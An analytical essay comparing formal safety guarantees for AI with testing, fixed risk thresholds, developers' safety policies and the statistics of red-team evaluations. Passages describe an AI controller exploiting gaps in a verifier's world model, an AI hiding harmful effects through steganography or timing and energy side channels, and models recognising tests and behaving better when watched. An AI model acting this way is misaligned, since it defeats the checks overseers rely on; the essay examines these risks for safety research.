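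The builder could leave a larger margin, but choosing its size means assuming how fast an unforeseen source of heat might act. Our conditional guarantee therefore avoids the charge of inconsistency, but the builder can't quote 0.144 per cent as the risk of the whole system. The true figure also includes the chance that an assumption fails and the monitor misses it or reacts too slowly. Engineers will usually have to estimate that chance from tests and experience, which are the kind of evidence the proof was meant to improve on.

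Slow detection matters less when failures do little harm. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, and the researchers approximated it with three extra springs. Nobody certified how wrong this approximation could be, but it was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann suggests that a monitor could switch to a backup controller if the real ball behaved differently from the simulated one; if it switched late, the robot would lose only a point.

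Dietterich is sceptical about proof, but he also wants systems to detect failed assumptions. The outline in his *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) includes detecting anomalies, near misses and departures from the conditions a system was designed for, and it treats design as never finished. On this point, he and Ammann disagree more about whether to call the result a guarantee than about what engineers should do.

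### Safeguards that people drop

Fetzer comes closest to stating this mechanism, because he warned against pursuing verification while holding a false belief about what it can do. But neither he nor the AI critics say explicitly that this belief would lead people to cancel tests or remove backups. Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk that verified software is no substitute for work on AI safety, but he was talking about research priorities.

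Paulson replies that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets us abandon testing altogether, and he offers seL4, the verified operating-system core, as a counterexample. He asked Gerwin Klein how its developers test it. They still test code the proof assumes to be correct, configurations the proof doesn't cover, performance and timing, and how the core works with other software. They even test verified code, to confirm that its interface is what they intended.

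This is evidence that verification and testing can coexist in one expert team, but it is weaker evidence about everyone else, since the people who wrote the proof know better than anyone what it leaves out. A hospital that isn't sure whether an AI system calculates doses correctly will probably have a nurse check each one. If it buys a system with a guarantee, a manager may ask why the hospital still pays for the checks. The manager might also approve the system for a ward where it would otherwise never have been used. The usual answer is that a guarantee should be one layer of protection among several, but that doesn't ensure that the hospital will keep the other layers.

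### An AI that finds what the model leaves out

Suppose the tank's cold-water pipe runs past the thermometer, so the reading falls 3 degrees below the true temperature whenever somebody draws hot water. A controller that ignored this error would overheat the tank only occasionally, by coincidence. But a controller trained to store as much cheap heat as possible may learn to switch the heater on at those moments, because the verifier permits it then. This can happen without any intent to cause harm, because the verifier blocks only actions that are dangerous according to the model, and training favours any profitable dangerous actions that the verifier fails to block.

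The general mechanism is a reconstruction, but Ammann says she has met critiques that include a special case of it. A highly intelligent AI might hide harmful effects in a solution that passes verification, for example by steganography (concealing a message inside something innocent). The general mechanism also follows from Omohundro's own premise that powerful AI systems will exploit every weakness, since a gap in the world model is a weakness.

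Ammann would counter steganography by proving that a solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Where this is too strict, she would limit how much information the choice of solution can carry. If an AI picks one of 1,024 equally acceptable delivery schedules, the choice can convey at most 10 bits.

A commenter pointed out that an AI might also send information by varying how fast it answers or how much energy it uses. Counting the possible answers would miss both. The limit on information does protect, but it depends on a model of how information gets out, and that model can be incomplete too.

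None of this makes testing safer than proof. A system trained until it passes a set of tests may exploit whatever the tests leave out, and an AI that can find a hole in a world model can presumably find one in a test suite. The mechanism makes admitted uncertainty safer only if people who admit it keep the AI away from the heater, while people with a proof connect the two.

### How far the word "guaranteed" travels

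Critics and some supporters describe this mechanism. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds said he had seen many papers that over-claim. The complaint is old. Paulson writes that a year after Fetzer's critique, his colleague Avra Cohn made a well-argued critique of claims that exaggerated what researchers had verified.

Writers can drop the conditions on a claim without intending to mislead. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" can in principle be deduced from its text. Barwise quoted the sentence without those four words, in an article about the difference between models and the world. After a mathematician complained, Barwise explained that earlier drafts had marked the omission with an ellipsis, which had somehow dropped out. PropCheck's guarantee was overstated in a similar way. The check covered a chip design,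 but Siemens's headline extended the guarantee to a safe landing on Mars, and even Dickson, who was arguing that the guarantee was narrow, extended it to the onboard software.

The argument over the name continued in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The commenter who called "guaranteed" a misnomer compared the approach to a slice of Swiss cheese, a safety engineering image in which every layer of protection has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Someone who appears to be Ammann replied that she didn't think of it that way. The first commenter answered that anything short of a panacea is Swiss cheese. Another participant suggested that Ammann meant only the approach itself, and that a portfolio of safety methods could still be Swiss cheese, with guaranteed safe AI as one slice.

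Both sides have a point. A guarantee with conditions is still a guarantee, and a proof may have no gaps within its world model, which isn't true of a red-team exercise. But the commenter was asking what the word suggests to people who haven't read the conditions, and to them "guaranteed safe" sounds like a promise about the world. Ammann says the approach does not promise "100% safety", but this corrects the impression only for people who read that statement.

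### What the objection has to show

A stated assumption is worse than admitted uncertainty only if the total risk is higher with the guarantee than without it. Critics must therefore show more than that the assumption can be false, because tests rest on assumptions too. They must show that people act differently because of the guarantee, perhaps by cancelling a red-team exercise, doing without a second thermometer or releasing a system they would otherwise have held back. They must also show that the added harm exceeds the harm the proof prevents while its assumptions hold. This depends on what people do once they have a proof, so neither Fetzer's distinction between algorithms and machines nor a list of failed Mars probes can establish it.

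## The case for a fixed safety standard instead of a comparison

The arguments so far are all comparisons between approaches. A regulator might object that a system can be safer than every rival and still be too dangerous to use.

Suppose the operator of a national power grid is considering putting an AI in charge. Its engineers estimate that a system backed only by tests would have a 5 per cent chance each year of blacking out the country. With a guarantee, the estimate falls to 2 per cent, even allowing for the chance that the guarantee's assumptions are false. The guarantee is better than the tests, but comparing the two leaves out the option of not deploying the AI. The staff and software that run the grid today carry a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, so on safety grounds the operator should keep them.

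Not deploying a system can also lead to deaths. Human drivers kill people, so a regulator who kept a safer self-driving car off the road would allow some deaths that the car would have prevented. We could therefore count the present arrangement as one of the alternatives and keep comparing, but the company usually does the comparing. It earns the profit from a deployment while other people bear much of the risk, and it can often find a worse alternative to compare its system with. If society sets a limit in advance, the company can no longer choose the standard its system has to meet.

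### Limits in aviation and the chemical industry

Aviation has the best-known limit of this kind. Under American and European guidance for large airliners, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once per billion flight hours. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft. The limit applies separately to each type of failure, such as losing all control of the elevators, not to the aircraft as a whole.

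According to the European guidance, regulators derived the number from past accidents. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, any particular catastrophic failure would then happen on average at most once in about 333 years, and one of the hundred about every three years.

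The fixed number started as a comparison with older aircraft, but a manufacturer can't meet it just by building something safer than a competitor's aircraft. Regulators also don't apply the number directly to software errors, because they know of no reliable way to estimate the probability of those errors. They require more rigorous development and checking where an error could do more damage. A promise to hold AI to aviation standards could therefore mean a numerical limit, a demanding process or both.

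A single number doesn't distinguish an accident that kills ten people from one that kills a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the societal risk curve, which does so by setting a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. Dutch planners long used such a curve for chemical plants. Under it, accidents that kill N or more people should happen at one plant no more than 1/(1,000 × N²) times a year. For ten deaths, the limit is once in 100,000 years, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes it a hundred times stricter.

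Suppose a plant wants to replace its old control system with an AI, and engineers have estimated the risks of both:

| Deaths in one accident | Limit | Old system | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 80,000 years | Once in 200,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10 million years | Once in 1 million years | Once in 2 million years |

The AI system is safer in both rows, but in the lower one its risk is five times the limit. A comparison would therefore lead the plant to install it, but under the curve the plant shouldn't be running with either system until someone reduces the risk of a very large accident.

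The curve is harder to apply to AI because the same system can be copied to many sites. If a thousand plants install the same controller and each just meets the limit for accidents that kill ten people, society can expect such an accident about once a century. A regulator has to decide whether the limit applies to each installation or to all the copies together.

### Tegmark's ban and Omohundro's stronger claim

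Tegmark wants a legal threshold for AGI. In a talk before his 2025 one, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, he proposed banning AGI without provable safety bounds, then immediately softened this to "quantitative safety bounds at least". He compared it to the law on medicines, under which nobody may sell a drug without a bound on how many patients will suffer side effects.

The comparison with drug approval supports putting the burden of proof on the developer, since nobody has to show that a new drug is harmful to keep it off the market. But drug companies get their bounds from clinical trials, which are tests, so the analogy supports a fixed standard but not mathematical proof. Tegmark wants more than trials because, he argues, a superintelligent adversary, or a person using superintelligence, would look for any way around a safeguard. He therefore wants the harm to be impossible under the laws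 of physics.

A ban on AGI without a quantitative safety bound would also need to set a maximum acceptable risk. Otherwise, a developer could comply by reporting at most a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. Drug regulators accept worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill. If lawmakers copied them, the maximum risk for an AI system would depend partly on its benefits.

Omohundro claims, as a matter of fact rather than law, that a complex system without a formal safety proof is very likely unsafe. If he is right, no such system could meet a sensible threshold, and there would be little to compare. He cites the danger of powerful attackers and Gödel's completeness theorem, which he takes to show that any safety property a system has can be proved.

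The theorem supports less than that. It shows only that any statement true in every situation compatible with a given set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Suppose nobody knows how much a minute of heating can warm our water tank. The tank may in fact never reach 50 degrees, but the engineers can't prove this from their axioms, which also allow a more powerful heater. A proof may also exist without anyone having found it. So the lack of a proof does not show that a system is dangerous.

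Omohundro also says that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. That is plausible, but engineers can make a system safe on purpose without a formal proof. Airliners are very safe because of redundancy, analysis, testing and lessons from past accidents, though nobody has proved a whole airliner safe. His claim is more convincing for systems under attack by a capable AI, where past accidents are a poor guide.

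### An absolute demand and a comparative defence

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a fixed standard in their position paper on guaranteed safe AI. They expect that some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and argue that these systems should meet standards at least as strict. They would require developers of systems above some level of risk or capability to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in safety, and they argue that tests alone cannot justify it. But they answer the objection that the world model will be wrong with a comparison, saying that every other strategy needs assumptions too.

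The two positions are consistent if they concern different decisions. Someone can believe that no current method is good enough for a dangerous system and also that proof is the most promising method to develop. Ammann's conclusion that the approach deserves investment fits this reading.

An absolute standard and a comparison conflict if someone uses the first to reject testing and the second to excuse proof. The argument against testing is partly that later use may not resemble the tests. A guarantee that relies on a doubtful world model has a similar weakness, so if a doubtful assumption disqualifies the tests, it also disqualifies the guarantee. Accepting the guarantee because its rivals are no better would also justify accepting the tests. Under a fixed standard, the lack of an accurate enough world model would be a reason not to deploy the system, rather than a reason to accept a weaker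 guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues also hope that systems with guarantees can stay competitive with systems without them. If everyone obeyed a strict standard, a dangerous system without adequate evidence of safety wouldn't be on the market. Competitiveness matters more if some developers can ignore the standard, and this possibility is also the main argument for relative standards.

### If a less careful developer will deploy anyway

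A company that refuses to deploy doesn't stop its rivals from deploying. If a careless developer will release a powerful model whatever happens, a careful one may reduce the total risk by releasing a competing model that uses the best safety methods available, even if those methods fall short of an ideal standard.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed its safety policy for roughly this reason. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level, regardless of what others did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It adds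 that this situation has not yet arisen.

Under an appendix on competitors, Anthropic will delay development and deployment in either of two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their overall risk reduction.

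Neither promise applies if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. In that case Anthropic may continue if it argues, in a "marginal risk analysis", that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems pose anyway. If this analysis plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say so when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it considers its own contribution small. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, which still has an appendix on competitors.

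Whether a second developer lowers the risk depends on what its model replaces. Suppose a careless company's model has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful company's model has a 1 per cent chance. If the careful company takes the market and the careless one gives up, the risk falls to 1 per cent. If both release their models and the dangers are independent, it rises to almost 5 per cent. Anthropic's argument relies more on research and influence than on driving others out of the market, so the benefits of that research and influence would have to outweigh the risk its own models add. Every developer can also justify continuing by pointing to the others, and if they all do, none of them stops.

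Fixed thresholds work less well when a company applies them to itself. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered burdensome measures or even a pause. Having an outside assessor apply the threshold would reduce this problem.

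In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an author who takes significant responsibility for the change points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might. But the author concedes that people could easily have thought the company was, in the author's words, "binding ourselves to the mast". A LessWrong commenter on the post called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy massive. The commenter has a point, because people who relied on the old policy could expect Anthropic to stop at a given level of risk, and now they also need to know how its competitors are doing.

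### The evidence Anthropic and OpenAI accept

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for a "strong argument", which may draw on tests of capabilities, monitoring, restrictions on the model and evidence about its tendency to deceive. Anthropic's own plan includes interpretability and red-teaming. A formal guarantee could contribute to such an argument, but the policy doesn't require one or set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Several of the recommendations are comparisons. For example, a developer should argue that using or stealing its models will not make people "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

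The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether Anthropic's risk assessment is adequate. Outside review is required only if a report covers highly capable models and the company has removed information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment. It thinks third parties should ideally judge the arguments of all relevant developers.

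In its September 2026 statement, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

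A safety case implies a threshold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk. Neither definition specifies how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's proposed evidence comes mostly from safeguards and attempts to defeat them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should check training data, track whether models recognise tests, and red-team the sandboxes meant to contain the models. The guidelines don't cover deployment. In the review described in Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines"), a colleague looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report. Senior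 leaders then examine the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

These conditions are fixed, like aviation's rules for developing software, but none of those in either news report sets a maximum probability of harm. OpenAI's separate rule for deployment, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires a system with "High" capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before release. This rule has the form of a threshold, but someone still has to decide what counts as sufficient.

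OpenAI has since asked for limits that also bind its competitors. In September 2026 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of this pause as a reason for common standards. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe, but it indicates a model's capability, not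 how safely it behaves.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. This position at least treats not building a system as a real option.

### Choosing a method and permitting a deployment

Someone choosing a safety method, such as a grid operator with a fixed assurance budget or a research funding agency, should compare the methods.

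A regulator needs a threshold to decide whether an AI may be deployed. Suppose the regulator allows at most a 0.1 per cent chance of a national blackout per year. The AI with a guarantee has a 2 per cent chance, so it doesn't get permission, even though it is the better candidate for further work. The limit should be the same whether the evidence comes from proof or from tests, and the risk estimate should include the chance that the assumptions are false. Otherwise a developer could qualify with a valid proof that relies on a convenient but inaccurate model of the world.

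Comparisons can still help set the limit, as they did in aviation. A regulator might accept more risk from an AI that detects pathogens during a pandemic than from one that writes advertisements, because delaying the pathogen detector would lead to deaths. But the regulator should set the limit for a whole class of systems before a particular developer applies.

A company whose rivals face no limit is in a harder position, because pausing may not make the world safer. But that doesn't make its system acceptably safe, and the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it. A government can impose the same limit on every developer in its territory, so none can use unrestricted domestic rivals as an excuse, but foreign competitors remain a problem without an international agreement.

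## What red-teaming, evaluations and interpretability can bound

A regulator who applies the same limit to every system needs a number from the developer, whatever the evidence behind it. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI argue that red-teaming, evaluations and interpretability give weaker bounds than a proof, or none at all. On Dalrymple and colleagues' proposed scale, a formula for what a search has missed first appears at level 8, far above ordinary testing. But elementary statistics can give a bound at much lower levels, provided the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet.

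### The rule of three

Suppose engineers run the water tank's controller through 1,000 simulated days, chosen at random from the kinds of day it will face, and the tank never overheats. Let p be the probability that it overheats on any one day. If the days are independent, the chance that it never overheats in 1,000 days is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. If p were 1 per cent, this chance would be about 4 in 100,000, so the engineers can be fairly sure that p is below 1 per cent. If p were 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 37 per cent, so they can't rule that rate out.

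Statisticians often draw the line at 5 per cent. They look for the failure rate at which n clean trials in a row would have exactly a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 1,000 clean days, the upper limit is 0.3 per cent a day, with 95 per cent confidence. This means that if the true rate is above the limit, a clean record will turn up less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the limit is right is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

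The guarantee for the tank bounded the risk at 0.144 per cent a day. To match that bound by testing, the engineers would need about 2,080 days without a failure, which is quick in a simulator but takes almost six years on the real tank. Heuristic methods can therefore give bounds, at least when an evaluation samples at random.

When many trials are practical, the upper limit on a failure rate can be very low. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports tests of language models on templates of school mathematics problems. Where a model made no mistakes in about a million trials, the upper limit was 5.3 failures in a million. The rule of three would give 3 in a million. The higher figure matches a stricter standard, under which a model whose true failure rate equalled the limit would have only a 1 in 200 chance of making no mistakes, instead of 1 in 20.

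### What testers have to assume

These limits hold only if the test inputs are representative, the trials are independent, the scoring is correct and the system behaves the same in tests as in use, and any of these conditions can fail.

Whether test inputs represent real use was already a concern for conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert results from one environment to another. For AI, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that real users had sent to chatbots. On one measure of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 when compared with each other and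 0.057 when compared with the users' messages.

Kaur points out that this comparison covers only ordinary use. The test prompts may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for comparison. Without an assumption linking the test inputs to later inputs, a clean result puts no limit on later harm, because dangerous inputs could be almost absent from the test but common in use.

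Results are not independent when testers write many variants of the same prompt, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 0.6 to about 2 per cent. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate, but correlation always makes a record with no failures less informative.

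Developers don't always publish enough to make such a correction. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on Claude 2 stated that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report didn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive one.

Asking each question only once can also hide failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports on giving models the same prompts repeatedly. The measured failure rate was close to zero after a few repetitions and settled at a higher level only after more. Failures occurred about 5.5 per cent of the time even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

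Scoring errors affect the limit. If an automatic judge misses half of all harmful answers, 1,000 clean trials support an upper limit of 0.6 per cent instead of 0.3. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. In such tests, the main doubts concern the equipment that runs them and the program that decides whether each result is correct.

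### Why tests cannot show very low failure rates

This kind of testing cannot verify that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, a failure-free test would have to last three times as long, or about 342 years with 10,000 copies.

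Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years. They thought this would rarely help, because slow systems usually need longer for each calculation and someone also has to check the answers. For an AI that acts in the physical world, fast tests also require a simulator, so the tester depends on a model of the world, as someone writing a proof does.

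Fixing errors during testing doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers had removed one bug after another. For one program, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each remaining bug is rarer than the one before, so testers wait longer to find it and gain less from removing it.

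Another idea is to write three versions of a program and take the majority output, which works best if the versions fail independently. If each independently fails once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Ruling out rare shared failures by testing takes as long as testing the whole system. Shared failures are also a concern when people use several AI models with similar training to check one another.

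Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They calculated that if a program has run for T hours without failing, an observer with no earlier opinion about its reliability should put the probability of its surviving another t hours at T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving another million. The observer can be more confident only by starting with good reasons to trust the program, and a proof might supply some.

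Others have credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied setting one, because the limit depends on the system, the budget and the available evidence. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, also accepts that tests put an upper bound on dangerous failures but says the bound is too high for systems such as aircraft controls.

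Heavy use makes rare failures matter more, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. If a chatbot sends a million replies a day and one in 100,000 is dangerous, it will give about ten dangerous answers a day.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company that may have a commercial interest in how others test their systems. But the calculations are simple, and repeating them gives the same results.

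False certification happens when a harmful system passes a test without a single failure. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 per cent of prompts, the chance that it passes a test of 299 prompts is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5 per cent. This is the shortest test that brings the chance below 5 per cent. But if the harm rate is 0.1 per cent, a model will pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench 59 per cent of the time.

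Kaur also asks how well a clean result distinguishes a worse model from a better one. Suppose the worse model has a harm rate of 0.1 per cent and the better one has half that rate. The worse model passes 520 prompts with a probability of 59.4 per cent and the better one with a probability of 77.1 per cent. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, is 0.77. Someone who thought both rates equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the worse one only slightly, from 50 per cent to 43.5 per cent.

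This is partly because the two models are so similar. If the worse model is instead compared with one that never causes harm, the ratio is 0.59 and the probability of the worse model falls to 37 per cent, so the evidence of safety is still weak.

Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds. The factor a regulator should demand depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model initially seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the clean result has to change the odds by a factor of 100. The table gives the number of clean, independent trials needed to meet several standards. The last two columns compare the stated harm rate with half that rate.

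| Harm rate | False certification below 5 per cent | Odds change tenfold | Odds change a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test collections that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A clean run on it would be good evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100, but wouldn't meet any of these standards for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

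Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most that testers could feasibly run. With that many trials, a clean result can shift the odds between a harm rate and half that rate by a factor of two only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000 (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by half of 100,000). A factor of two is a weak standard, and a tenfold shift requires a rate above about 4.6 in 100,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 for the same number of trials because it is based on whether a clean record would be surprising at a given rate, not on whether the record can distinguish that rate from half of it.

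The budget of 100,000 isn't fixed either. The mathematics tests used a million trials because a computer could write the problems and check the answers. Running that many is harder when an expert has to judge whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. Kaur argues that if models give such answers at a rate below the boundary, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other evidence, but doesn't claim to know the actual rate.

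Kaur finds that at a harm rate of 1 per cent, 520 clean prompts carry 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This is less striking than it sounds, because a model with that rate would be expected to fail about five times, so a single failure, like a clean record, counts in favour of the safer model. For rare harms, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean record. If testers can reproduce the failure, it also shows that the model is capable of the harm, which no number of clean trials can rule out.

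### Lower limits from fewer trials

Researchers have tried to avoid running hundreds of thousands of trials by using importance sampling, in which they sample from a modified model that fails more often and then correct for the change. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that when the modified model produced few of the kinds of failure that the real one produced, some estimates were far too low. Others were far too high because they depended on a single rare failure that happened to turn up. The method works well if the modified model fails in the same ways as the real one, but researchers can't easily confirm that without already knowing the failures.

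Testers can also divide a dangerous task into steps. Phuong and colleagues (2024) used a task with four milestones and started each of two Gemini models ten times at each milestone. Both models failed every time. If each model's forty attempts had been at the complete task, the upper limit on its chance of success would have been about 8.8 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence. But a model has to pass all four milestones to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. At the same confidence, the upper limit on its chance of completing the whole task in one run is 0.088 to the power of four, or about 6 in 100,000.

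In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what such a record implies for a model that keeps trying. They allowed at most a 1 per cent chance that it would ever finish the task and counted every try at a milestone as one attempt. The record supports this limit for 169 attempts if each failure sends the model back to the beginning (185 with a more exact computer calculation), but for only 10 if the model keeps its progress.

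Most of the precision here comes from assuming that the model has no other route to the goal, that no hidden cause makes it succeed at every milestone at once, and that it does no better at a milestone it reached by itself than at one where the testers placed it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests don't check the last assumption, and they cite research in which step-by-step estimates were lower than the success rate on the whole task. Their limit depends on its assumptions, as a guarantee does, and to their credit they state them next to the result.

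### What a skilled red team adds

Random sampling is a slow way to find a rare weakness. A skilled attacker studies the system and tries what seems most likely to work, so a failed attack can be much stronger evidence of safety than a harmless answer to a random prompt.

Suppose a red team would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. It would then fail against an unsafe model 10 per cent of the time and a safe one 90 per cent of the time, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Testers would need about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. Kaur made up the red team's two success rates to illustrate the mathematics, and real ones are hard to find.

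To measure the 90 per cent, a developer must test how often the red team finds the dangerous capability in a model known to have it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Measuring how often the red team would appear to succeed against a model that is safe enough is even harder. An expert who tries a hundred prompts and learns from each has run only one independent trial. A second trial requires starting again, preferably with someone else.

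Developers more often report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Kaur's example shows why this is a poor measure of how much a test reveals. If a red team breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 90 per cent of safe ones, its success rate is high, but its failure to break a particular model is no evidence that the model is safe. If it instead breaks 85 per cent of safe models, five failed campaigns still provide less evidence than one failed campaign by the team that can distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

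The rate is also hard to compare between systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the rate is only an estimate, and that comparing two rates is meaningful only if both studies are estimating comparable things. Researchers have to define the attacks, the attacker's resources and what counts as success. For example, an attack that works on 2 per cent of attempts has a 64 per cent chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts, so one study might report 2 per cent and another 64 per cent for the same attack on the same model.

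The result also depends on the judge, the program or person who scores the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the harm that researchers care about. In their example, if harm were defined as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", the score would be precise but unrelated to safety. If a developer reports a fall from 40 to 20 per cent, the model may be safer, or the developer may have used weaker attacks or a more lenient judge.

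A red team can be valuable even if it doesn't put a number on the risk. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red teams should question a project's basic assumptions before anyone builds the system, including whether AI is needed at all. A team that asks what happens when the sun heats the water tank has found a gap that a thousand simulated days without sunshine would miss. But the developer still doesn't know how many similar problems remain.

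### Models that recognise tests

Experiments have since supported Dalrymple and colleagues' worry that an AI system may recognise when it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported experiments in which models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. In one experimental run, the share of cases with signs of this awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness made models less likely to act covertly, so a good score could partly reflect that the model recognised the test.

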